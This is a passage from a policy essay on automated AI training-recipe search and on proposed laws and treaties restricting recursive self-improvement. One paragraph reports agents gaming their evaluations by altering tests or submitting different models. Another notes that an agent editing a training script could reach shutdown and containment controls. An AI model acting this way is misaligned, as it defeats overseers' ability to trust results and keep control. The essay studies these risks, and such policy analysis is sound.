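The best method, Centaur, combined the two approaches. CMA-ES proposed every trial, but in 30 percent of cases a language model saw the proposal and the state of the search, and could replace the proposal. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a device batch size of 61 and a total batch of 133,143 tokens. Drawing on general knowledge, the language model changed these to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and switched to a form of attention that needs less memory. The resulting model was the best so far in that run. With a 27-billion-parameter language model, raising its share of trials from 30 to 50 percent improved Centaur's result from 0.9763 to 0.9746, but at 80 percent the result was 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone.

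SRO's scores also fell when the language model's own confidence replaced the statistical selection of trials. In both systems, the language model was more useful for suggesting candidates than for keeping track of the evidence.

The comparison covers one small task, and Ferreira and colleagues gave the agents no internet access or other tools, though Karpathy considers such tools part of his system's strength. They also did not count the time the language models spent thinking, which favored the agents. The result may not last, because stronger models generally edited the code better. A 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing from editing the script, the 27-billion-parameter version reached 0.9814, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.9826, did not fit this trend. Developers have released stronger language models since this test, which may improve the agents but will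 not improve TPE.

### Agents in an open contest

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a comparison with human researchers. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight processors. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

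Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents sped up low-level code, reorganized how the processors share the work, and adjusted the learning rate and the length of the training passages. One of them also found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none introduced a new core idea. But a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. The contest also doesn't track failed attempts, the agents' computing costs, or how closely people directed the agents.

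Shallow ideas can still have large effects. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup to shallow and moderate contributions. Some of the contest's small-scale discoveries also carry over to very large models. Muon, an optimizer that a person invented for the speedrun, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

METR also mentions AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, as anecdotal evidence that agents can speed up AI research. AlphaEvolve sped up GPU kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic. Searching for faster kernels avoids much of the transfer problem because developers can time a new kernel on the hardware they will use and check that it gives the right answers.

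### Overfitting and gaming the score

Any search that keeps the best of many trials will partly select for luck. SRO chose its final models by their scores on half the questions in most benchmarks, then reported results on the full sets, which included those same questions. The final averages were within 0.8 points of the earlier ones, but this is weaker evidence than a test on entirely new questions would be.

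An agent can also raise the score without improving the model in the intended way. RegMix offers little opportunity for this because it returns only a list of shares. An agent that searches the internet for training data may find the benchmark questions, and one that writes code may be able to alter the test or submit a different model. Liu, Tang and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents gaming their evaluations when they had the chance on PostTrainBench, a benchmark for automated post-training.

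Their safeguards show how much people have to specify when the proposer can do more than pick values. The training data may not include benchmark questions, answers or reworded versions of them. Agents may not change the evaluation scripts, and every submitted model must be derived from the assigned one. SRO's fixed program enforces this last rule by training only from the assigned model. The two rival agent systems run their own training and were given the rule in the prompt.

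## What current proposals to limit self-improving AI say

A law can regulate an agent such as AutoData's through its capacities, the work developers give it, or the results of that work. A rule on capacity applies to a language model that could carry out AI research, even if its owner uses it only for email. A rule on activity applies once someone uses the model to work on another model. A rule on results applies to any improvement of a certain kind, including one a person finds by hand.

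Current proposals include examples of each. None is law, so developers currently have no AutoML exemption, though drafters could include one.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The broadest American proposal is S. 5493, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders' office announced it on September 3, 2026, in the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the sponsors introduced it on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules.

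The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed before the bill was introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill itself covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither DoReMi nor AutoData comes close to meeting either definition.

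The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan reports that it would start immediately and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

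Training DoReMi's 8-billion-parameter target model took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly one two-thousandth of the threshold. AutoData's largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters. The pause would therefore not cover either experiment. It is less clear whether it would cover the same searches if a developer ran them to prepare a model above the threshold, since the runs would be small but would be part of developing a large system.

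### The precursor traits

The ban on precursor traits matters more for recipe search because it has no such size limit in the published accounts. According to an article by Del Schlangen in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, and internal use within a company counts as deployment. The first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development.

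Other traits include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary. Roll Call and Reason describe an outright ban on systems with the listed traits.

Schlangen mainly objects that the ban would reach models already in use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is nearly the wording of the first trait. Schlangen also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen grants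 that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

A court could read the trait more narrowly, taking automating "the process" of AI research to mean doing all of it, from choosing the question to judging the result. Under that reading, a model that only writes and runs experiments would not have the trait. But the sponsors' description of current models makes this reading harder to defend, and a developer who risked prison would have little reason to rely on it.

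Whether the law covers DoReMi depends on how the law is interpreted. If it requires automation of research as a whole, DoReMi is far outside it, since DoReMi is a formula that sets 22 domain weights. If automating any part of research is enough, DoReMi could qualify, and so could grid search, provided the law counts such programs as AI systems. A prosecutor could also argue that DoReMi "greatly accelerates" development, because Xie and colleagues reported a 2.6-fold reduction in the training needed to reach a given accuracy.

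AutoData is easier to classify, because the capacity belongs to the general-purpose language models that served as its agents. The ban would apply to those models, and AutoData would lose its proposer. AutoData's tiny measured gains would make no difference, because a rule on capacity does not depend on the result of any one experiment.

The sponsors' one-page summary does not mention an exemption for hyperparameter search or AutoML. Adding one to the precursor ban would be awkward because the ban applies to what a system is capable of, however the system is used. A company could use its language model only for exempt tuning and still possess a system with a forbidden capacity. To protect DoReMi, the drafter would do better to define which programs count as AI systems.

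### Penalties and prospects

Under Sanders and Casar's bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. In a blog post about the bill, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Ganglani (2026) explains that this means dissolution by a court, and contrasts it with the EU's AI Act, whose heaviest fines are 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

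Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly disregarding a substantial risk. An engineer could therefore be liable without intending to break the law if they have read the list of traits, suspect that a tuning agent has one of them, and use the agent anyway. Because the penalties are so severe, vague wording could discourage routine work that no prosecutor would pursue.

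Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements of the bill from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, but reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

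### Two planned bans on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since proposed a shorter bill. In early November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In a podcast interview released on November 11, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. The ban would last until people have better control of the situation. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493.

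According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Among commentators, Schlangen describes recursive self-improvement as AI that iteratively designs and builds better AI. Ganglani describes it as a system's ability to improve its own design without human intervention, and regards automated hyperparameter search as a weak form of it.

Ganglani's example does not fit his definition well, because a program that searches for a learning rate improves another model's training but does not change itself. Still, the example shows how easily a reader can extend an undefined term to routine tuning.

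If the shorter bill reused the first precursor trait, DoReMi and AutoData would be treated as they are under S. 5493. A ban on the cycle itself, in which an AI system helps build a better one that then does the same, would probably cover neither. DoReMi discards its small models. AutoData's agents selected text for models far weaker than themselves, and none of those models became an agent. If the same agent chose data for its own successor, the case would be much harder to decide, and the bill would need to specify whether the ban applies after one turn of the cycle.

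Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act raises the same question. CNBC reported on it on September 28, 2026, from a summary Khanna had shared. The next day, Stan (2026) noted in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* that The Next Web had not seen the bill. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that independently alter their main objectives or the controls for containing them and shutting them down. Developers could resume such work once federal safeguards exist and an agency approves it.

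This is closer to a rule on behavior than the precursor list is, because it is triggered by a model improving itself rather than merely being able to. It would not cover DoReMi on any ordinary reading, and it probably would not cover AutoData as long as its agents work on separate, weaker models. The part about objectives and shutdown controls has little to do with recipe search, although an agent that can edit a whole training script might be able to reach those controls if they are in the same code.

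Under Khanna's plan, the new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, license the training and deployment of models, and receive reports from independent auditors working inside every frontier laboratory. These auditors could help resolve doubtful cases by checking whether a "hyperparameter search" was a list of learning rates or an agent redesigning the next model. The agency would be unlikely to supervise a university group running DoReMi on a few processors in this way, though the plan's summary, as reported, does not expressly exempt such a group.

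Employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorized system. "Knowingly" is a narrower standard than the recklessness standard in S. 5493. Khanna said he based the plan on talks with nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), not on requests from AI executives.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

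Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have introduced a bill that would measure AI self-improvement without banning it. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes three provisions:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would track how well AI systems research and develop later AI models on their own.
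- Federal evaluators who have testing agreements with companies could request internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work was completed without human review and how the company arrived at them.
- Federal tests of frontier models before release would have to measure their ability to carry out AI research autonomously.

The sponsors present the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Whitesides argues that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how quickly companies are automating this work.

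The bill combines tests of a model's capacity for autonomous research with figures on a company's activity. A model used as AutoData's agent would be a natural candidate for the tests, and a frontier company that ran a similar search internally might have to include it in its figures. DoReMi would not score on a test of autonomous research because it cannot choose an experiment.

An exemption matters much less here because misclassifying work leads to paperwork, not a prison sentence. But the figures would still need to distinguish between kinds of search. If a company counted every overnight sweep of learning rates as work completed without human review, its total might have been high for years, and a real handover of research to agents would be hard to detect. Separate totals for fixed searches and for agents that write their own procedures would be more useful, and might give later drafters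 evidence about where to set a limit.

### A Narrow Path

Some proposals from outside legislatures go further. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 policy plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, includes a rule against AIs improving AIs. The rule covers the activity itself, whether or not a full cycle of self-improvement has occurred. Some critics have found it too broad and others too weak, and Miotti and colleagues have debated the point with them.

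Recipe search gives both complaints some support. The rule clearly covers AutoData, in which one AI system writes the program that chooses another's training data. Read literally, it also covers DoReMi, because one neural network's losses determine what another learns from. A rule that covers DoReMi would also cover a great deal of ordinary engineering, including most searches that use a proxy model. Humans made the important choices in DoReMi when they wrote its formula, but a short prohibition has no obvious way to account for that.

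The rule also does not stop people from making the same improvements. A ban on AIs improving AIs would have allowed the Muon optimizer, which a person invented, while banning an agent that found a much smaller gain. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop capabilities from rising, but much less serious if the aim is to keep people in charge of how they rise.

### MIRI's draft treaty and agreement

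MIRI, which has long warned of extinction from superintelligence, has published a draft treaty and a longer proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict research based on its result, a gain in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier models, whether a person, a formula or an agent found the improvement.

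Developing DoReMi for frontier models would be restricted research, because its stated benefit is to reach the same accuracy with less training. AutoData would be restricted for the same reason. It is less clear whether running the existing DoReMi software on a new dataset would be restricted. The developer would be using a known method without improving it, but the resulting mixture may still make a frontier model more efficient to train.

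An AutoML exemption in such a treaty would allow a program to search for a better data mixture but still prohibit a researcher from working one out by hand. This would give companies a reason to automate the work that other proposals want people to keep doing. To protect routine engineering, a drafter would have to exempt small or established methods in general, whether a person or a program carries them out.

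### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a delay instead of a ban in November 2026. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, and Amodei suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days. Critics replied that this is too short.

If a fixed wait applies once per generation of models, it slows self-improvement proportionally more when generations are shorter. If a company needs six months to produce a successor, a 14-day wait adds about 8 percent to the cycle and a 90-day wait adds about half. If AI research agents cut the cycle to one month, 14 days adds nearly half and 90 days makes the cycle four times as long. However, the time available to examine each model stays the same, even if the models become harder to understand.

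A delay does not require anyone to decide which methods count as AutoML. DoReMi and AutoData could both continue, and a company would have no reason to relabel one as the other unless the delay also covered work on proxy models. If the delay did not cover that work, the company could keep searching in the meantime. At the pace of Karpathy's agent, about 350 training experiments a day, a 14-day delay would allow about 4,900. The successor's training would start later, but with a recipe that had gone through many more trials.

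## Would a hyperparameter exemption cover open-ended design?

Unlike a fixed waiting period, a ban with an AutoML exemption needs a legal definition of AutoML, and the definition would settle how much automated design work stays legal. A company that wanted to keep all of it legal could argue as follows:

1. The exemption defines the permitted work by a label, such as "hyperparameter search".
2. The label fits any choice that developers make before training.
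3. Language-model agents now make such choices by writing procedures.
4. Those choices affect how capable the resulting model is.
5. So the exemption permits the very work that the ban was for.

The drafter chooses whether an exemption uses a label. A label would be tempting because engineers recognize it and legislators could copy it from a textbook. The other premises are factual claims, some better supported than others.

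### What counts as a hyperparameter

A hyperparameter is usually defined as a setting that training does not learn. This definition doesn't limit how large or complicated the setting may be, and researchers use the term broadly. Ferreira and colleagues, who compared classical search with language models, count architecture, optimizer settings and ways of altering the training data as hyperparameters. They also write that Karpathy's autoresearch lets an agent "optimize hyperparameters by editing training code directly", which a company could quote in its defense.

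The same paper also distinguishes the search over 14 settings, which it calls "fixed", from the code editing, which it calls "unconstrained", and a prosecutor could quote that distinction. Karpathy also rejected the comparison of his system with older AutoML. The label can therefore be read to cover open-ended design, but experts disagree about whether it does.

The formal definition is more favorable to the company. A categorical hyperparameter is one whose values are unordered options, such as the choice of optimizer. Ferreira and colleagues' 14 settings include one, a pattern of short-range and long-range attention with six permitted values. Nothing in the definition says that there must be only six, or that each must be short. Let S be the set of all training scripts up to a certain length, and let J(x) be the score of the model that script x produces. The search is then for

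x* = the x in S with the highest J(x)

Here the whole training script is one categorical hyperparameter. Designing a complete training procedure becomes a hyperparameter search with a single variable.

Even in ordinary code, a hyperparameter can contain an entire script. Ferreira and colleagues found the 14 settings with a program that searches the training script for names in capital letters that are assigned a number or text. If a programmer stored a second script as text under such a name, the program would list that script as a hyperparameter.

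Some researchers already write their problems in this form. Meng and colleagues define AutoData's task as finding the selection algorithm with the highest score, out of a space of selection algorithms. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) searches for a program π that generates artificial training data, starting from a handwritten program with 28 rules. Its objective is

Ĵ(π) = L(D_val, θ(π, D_train))

where θ stands for the model trained with the program's output and the training data, and L scores that model on validation data. Replace π with a learning rate, and this is the objective of a textbook hyperparameter search.

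The encoding shows that the technical definition contains no grounds for a judge to reject the argument, though a judge might still reject it.

### Why the number of options is a poor test

A drafter might try to separate routine search from open-ended search by the number of options. Suppose a search sets the weights of 17 domains in steps of 5 percent. Each mixture is a way of dividing 20 equal units among 17 domains, so the number of mixtures is

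36! / (20! × 16!) = 7,307,872,110

or about 7.3 billion. Now suppose that an agent writes programs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible texts is 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Most of them are gibberish, but if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ were a working program, about 10⁶⁹⁹ would remain.

Despite this gap, the size of the search space is a poor legal test. If developers wrote the domain weights to 295 decimal places, there would be more mixtures than programs, but each mixture would still be a list of 17 shares. A very small search space can also be dangerous, such as a choice between two finished training scripts for a frontier company's next model.

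A program can express selection rules that a mixture can't. A mixture has one number per domain, so two documents from the same domain always have the same chance of selection. In AutoData's best program, predictability raised a document's score more when the wording was varied, which no set of domain weights can reproduce. If every document were its own domain, weights could match the program's choices for one pool, but they wouldn't apply to new documents.

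Besides selecting documents, a program in a general-purpose language can download text, train another model, or write and run other programs, so one option in a search can contain a new search. A program is also much harder to inspect than a mixture. An official can see what a mixture does from its 17 numbers, but Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do.

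### Agents that write procedures

The premise that agents write procedures is true, at least on a small scale. AutoData's agents wrote 1,200 selection programs. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave general coding agents a similar job for models that handle both images and text. The researchers held the model, training recipe and tests constant, and the agents wrote rules for choosing the data. Within ten rounds, ordinary agents matched strong published methods. When agents had to cite and adapt an earlier method in every round, one built a rule that beat strong published methods with a tenth of their data.

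In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), an agent has more to decide. It starts with a budget and a model's scores in several subject areas, and writes principles for choosing data. It then searches a public collection of datasets, inspects what it downloads and fine-tunes the model. After testing the result, it revises its principles and its data, and chooses which of the models trained so far to train next. It repeats this for a set number of rounds.

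A lawyer could call each of these decisions a training setting, but "hyperparameter search" would be an odd name for the whole loop, and a judge might well agree.

Kang and colleagues conclude that open-ended prompting alone is not enough for reliable data research, and that agents must be required to use earlier methods. AutoData's programs gave no better loss than random selection at 1.3 billion parameters. At present the loophole would mostly protect experiments with modest results, unless companies have much better unpublished systems.

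### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The loophole would hardly matter if training choices had little effect on capability. The most discussed recent evidence on AI-assisted development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the benchmark scores of internal models, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

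The public evidence for METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speedup on well-specified tasks comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when other developers' models were included.

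METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the Associated Press reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also warned that the speedup might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

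Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up competitors. METR disclosed the redactions prominently and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment notes that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. Readers therefore have some public support for the twofold figure but must take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

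A rival explanation for the acceleration is large-scale reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's progress shows a similar single jump in late 2025, which could be the same effect arriving later. METR accepts that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, but thinks that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now.

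Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms and architecture that get more out of the same compute. A better training recipe, such as an improved data mixture, can count as one of these multipliers. If compute and multipliers each contribute half of the normal rate of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, multipliers have to grow three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra estimates that they would need to grow roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

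Neither she nor METR says how much of that increase came from searches over recipes. Much of it may have come from faster coding. Kwa (2026), also at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time and nothing else became faster, each researcher's output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high under a standard economic model. Because research also depends on compute, overall research would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa warns that AI-written code may be wordier or less useful than the code it replaced, and others at METR disagree with the modeling.

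### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's loss record is more relevant because most mixture searches use loss as their score. Pachocki published the record to promote loss as a shared metric for safety standards, although it also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Later models went below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

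In METR's analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record. The lines meet in February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times faster than before. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) sees the record as evidence that pretraining still brings gains.

The sudden drop could reflect a backlog of human work rather than research done by AI, and gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this possibility should be ruled out first. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Applying those results together, with plenty of unused compute, could produce the same drop. This explains the timing well, though gw does not claim that it is definitely true.

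The record also has weaknesses as a measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the set of test text is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. It adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from post-training.

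Two other findings suggest that loss is only part of capability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that when pretraining loss is held fixed, open reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best open models do overall. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

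Neither METR's assessment nor OpenAI's loss record isolates recipe search. The assessment combines every way AI helps Anthropic's staff. The loss record combines larger models, more data, better architectures and better recipes, and does not show whether a person, a regression or an agent chose any of them.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the smaller AI company Magic, offers more direct evidence that recipes matter. It describes a pretraining recipe more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of leading open models. With this recipe, Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro using about one-fiftieth of the operations, which is roughly half of what GPT-3 took. A run ten times larger then beat all publicly available open base models on tests of perplexity. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the larger run took about 1.6 × 10²⁴, or about a sixth of the 10²⁵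 threshold at which the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply. A good enough recipe can therefore keep a strong model below a compute threshold. This supports the premise that training choices matter in general, but Magic's figures do not show how much of the recipe came from automated search, so the contribution of agents remains unmeasured.

### Six cases

The table sorts five searches that researchers have run and one hypothetical case. AutoLLMResearch is the example of a language model that picks from a list, and SRO is the example of an agent that builds its own search space.

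| Case | Proposer | What one option can be | What people fix | What the result trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | A formula | A list of domain weights | Domains, formula and objective | A larger model |
| RegMix | Random draws, then a regression | A list of domain weights | Domains and objective | A larger model |
| Language model picking from a list | A small language model | One listed setting | List and objective | A larger model (tested on stored results) |
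| Agent writing a selection program (AutoData) | A frontier language model | Any program that selects documents | Pool, document features, number of documents and objective | Models far weaker than the agent |
| Agent building the search space (SRO) | A language model, with decision trees | A recipe using data that the agent found or made | Kinds of component and objective | Models far weaker than the agent |
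| Frontier model in repeated cycles | A frontier model, later its successor | Any training script | Perhaps only a general goal | The next proposer |

The cases do not form a simple scale from harmless to dangerous, because the proposer's capability and the number of options it has can vary separately. A language model that picks from a list, for example, is a more capable proposer than RegMix's regression but has fewer options.

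In the hypothetical case of repeated cycles, the search produces a better proposer, which then runs the next search. In the other five cases, the proposer ends no more capable than it started, apart from what it has learned from its trials. *ParetoRSI-Gym* has repeated rounds, but the models it trains do not take over the agent's job.

### Three sample wordings

These sample clauses are illustrations and come from no bill:

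- By name: "This ban does not apply to hyperparameter search, neural architecture search or other AutoML."
- By purpose: "This ban does not apply to the choice of training settings."
- By form: "This ban does not apply to an automated search if people fixed its search space and objective before it began."

A literal reading gives the following results.

| Case | By name | By purpose | By form |
|---|---|---|---|
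| DoReMi | Probably exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| RegMix | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Language model picking from a list | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| AutoData | Arguable | Probably exempt | Exempt if "all selection programs" is a fixed search space |
| SRO | Arguable | Arguable | Not exempt, unless the company redefines the search space |
| Frontier model in repeated cycles | Arguable | Probably exempt | Exempt if "all training scripts" is a fixed search space |

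The clause that names techniques is the most open to dispute. An agent that redesigns the next model could count as "other AutoML", since that term already includes searches for architectures and even for learning algorithms. The clause could also miss ordinary work that goes by another name. muP is a rule for scaling the learning rate and involves no search of its own. DoReMi's developers called their method domain reweighting, and NVIDIA presents CLIMB as data curation. A list of names would also go out of date quickly, and companies would learn to describe their work using the listed names.

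The purpose clause protects ordinary tuning better, but it also exempts the most. Designing a successor consists almost entirely of choosing how to train it, so there would be a good case for exempting a frontier model that wrote its successor's entire training recipe. Yet a strict reading of "settings" could exclude routine jobs such as removing duplicate pages, filtering out spam with a small classifier or generating practice problems, because these change the data. If the drafter added "before training", the clause would also exclude Aioli, which adjusts the data mixture during the run.

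Of the three clauses, the one about form comes closest to capturing how these searches differ. It exempts DoReMi, RegMix and the language model with a list, and on its face it excludes SRO, whose agent adds options as it goes. But a company could use the encoding trick here too, by declaring on the first day that the search space is every training script of up to a million tokens and the objective is the score on an internal test. The search would then qualify because people had fixed both, even though the agent could write any script within that limit.

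The drafter could respond by requiring people to list every option in advance. That would exclude RegMix, because nobody can list every possible set of shares, and it would exclude any search that treats the learning rate as a continuous number. Allowing numerical ranges as well as lists would solve that problem, but a list could still contain complete scripts.

The clause about form would also exclude some harmless searches. In CLIMB, a program groups documents into clusters that serve as the domains, so people do not fix the domains. Engineers often let a tuning program extend a range when the best value lies at its edge. Even the classical methods in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison might not qualify, since a program chose the 14 settings and people supplied only the ranges.

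Another gap in all three clauses is that they describe the search but not what the resulting model is for. Under each, a search that trains a small classroom model gets the same treatment as one that trains the next proposer if the methods are the same.

### How courts and agencies would read the exemption

Judges and regulators may not read the exemption literally. They often consider a law's purpose, and few would readily accept that Congress banned AI-designed successors and then permitted them in a clause about hyperparameters. In Commissioner v. Clark (1989), a tax case, the US Supreme Court said that it usually reads an exception narrowly to preserve the main rule. An agency could also publish guidance with examples, and most companies would follow it.

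This is a serious answer to the loophole argument, and it might well succeed in the hypothetical case of repeated cycles, but it is less dependable for the cases in between. In Encino Motorcars v. Navarro (2018), the Supreme Court gave exemptions from federal overtime law a "fair reading" rather than a narrow one. If the ban carries criminal penalties, the rule of lenity also requires courts to resolve serious ambiguity in the defendant's favor. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law.

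Reading the exemption by its purpose also requires facts that are hard to get. A company's filing might describe a "hyperparameter search over training configurations", which would be accurate for both a list of learning rates and an agent free to try whatever it chooses. METR's staff had eleven weeks of unusual access to Anthropic and still disagreed with each other about parts of the evidence. A regulator with only the filing would know much less, and the company might finish the successor before a court ruled.

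### The limits of mixture search

Another objection is that the exempt work cannot lead very far. Any fixed set of domains, target model and test has a best mixture, and once a search comes close to it, more searching brings little. Published results fit this. RegMix beat a mixture of web pages alone by half a point, and doubling the number of merged proxies eventually made DeMix's results worse. Cotra similarly argues that in research generally, each new compute multiplier takes more work to find than the one before.

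This objection would be nearly decisive if an exemption covered only domain weights, because legislators could exempt all such searches, including those with a frontier model as the proposer, and lose very little. But "hyperparameter search" and "AutoML" cover much more than domain weights. An agent that runs out of gains from the mixture can move on to the optimizer, the architecture or the generation of new data. These gains multiply, so five separate improvements of 20 percent each would make training about 2.5 times as efficient. Nobody knows how long an agent could keep finding such improvements, and the published experiments are too small to show it.

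### People still set the goal

People chose the objective in all five searches that researchers have run. Skeptics of recursive self-improvement doubt that AI can do without human-chosen objectives. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) relies mainly on a study that gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could build and run experiments but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning failed approaches.

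Information from Anthropic supports the same conclusion, at least for the first half of 2026. Kwa quotes Anthropic's April statement that AI's contribution was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". METR wrote in its November assessment that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but that Anthropic's researchers had described "signs of life" that this could change soon.

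These findings are a good reason to think that the hypothetical case has not yet happened, but they are a much weaker defense of the exemption. People set the goal both when they ask an agent to lower the loss on held-out code and when they ask it to produce a model that does better than itself on their research tests, but the second goal leaves nearly every design decision to the agent. Choosing the objective was a real constraint in RegMix because the search could return only a list of shares. It constrains an agent much less if the agent can write the whole training script.

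### The cost of having no exemption

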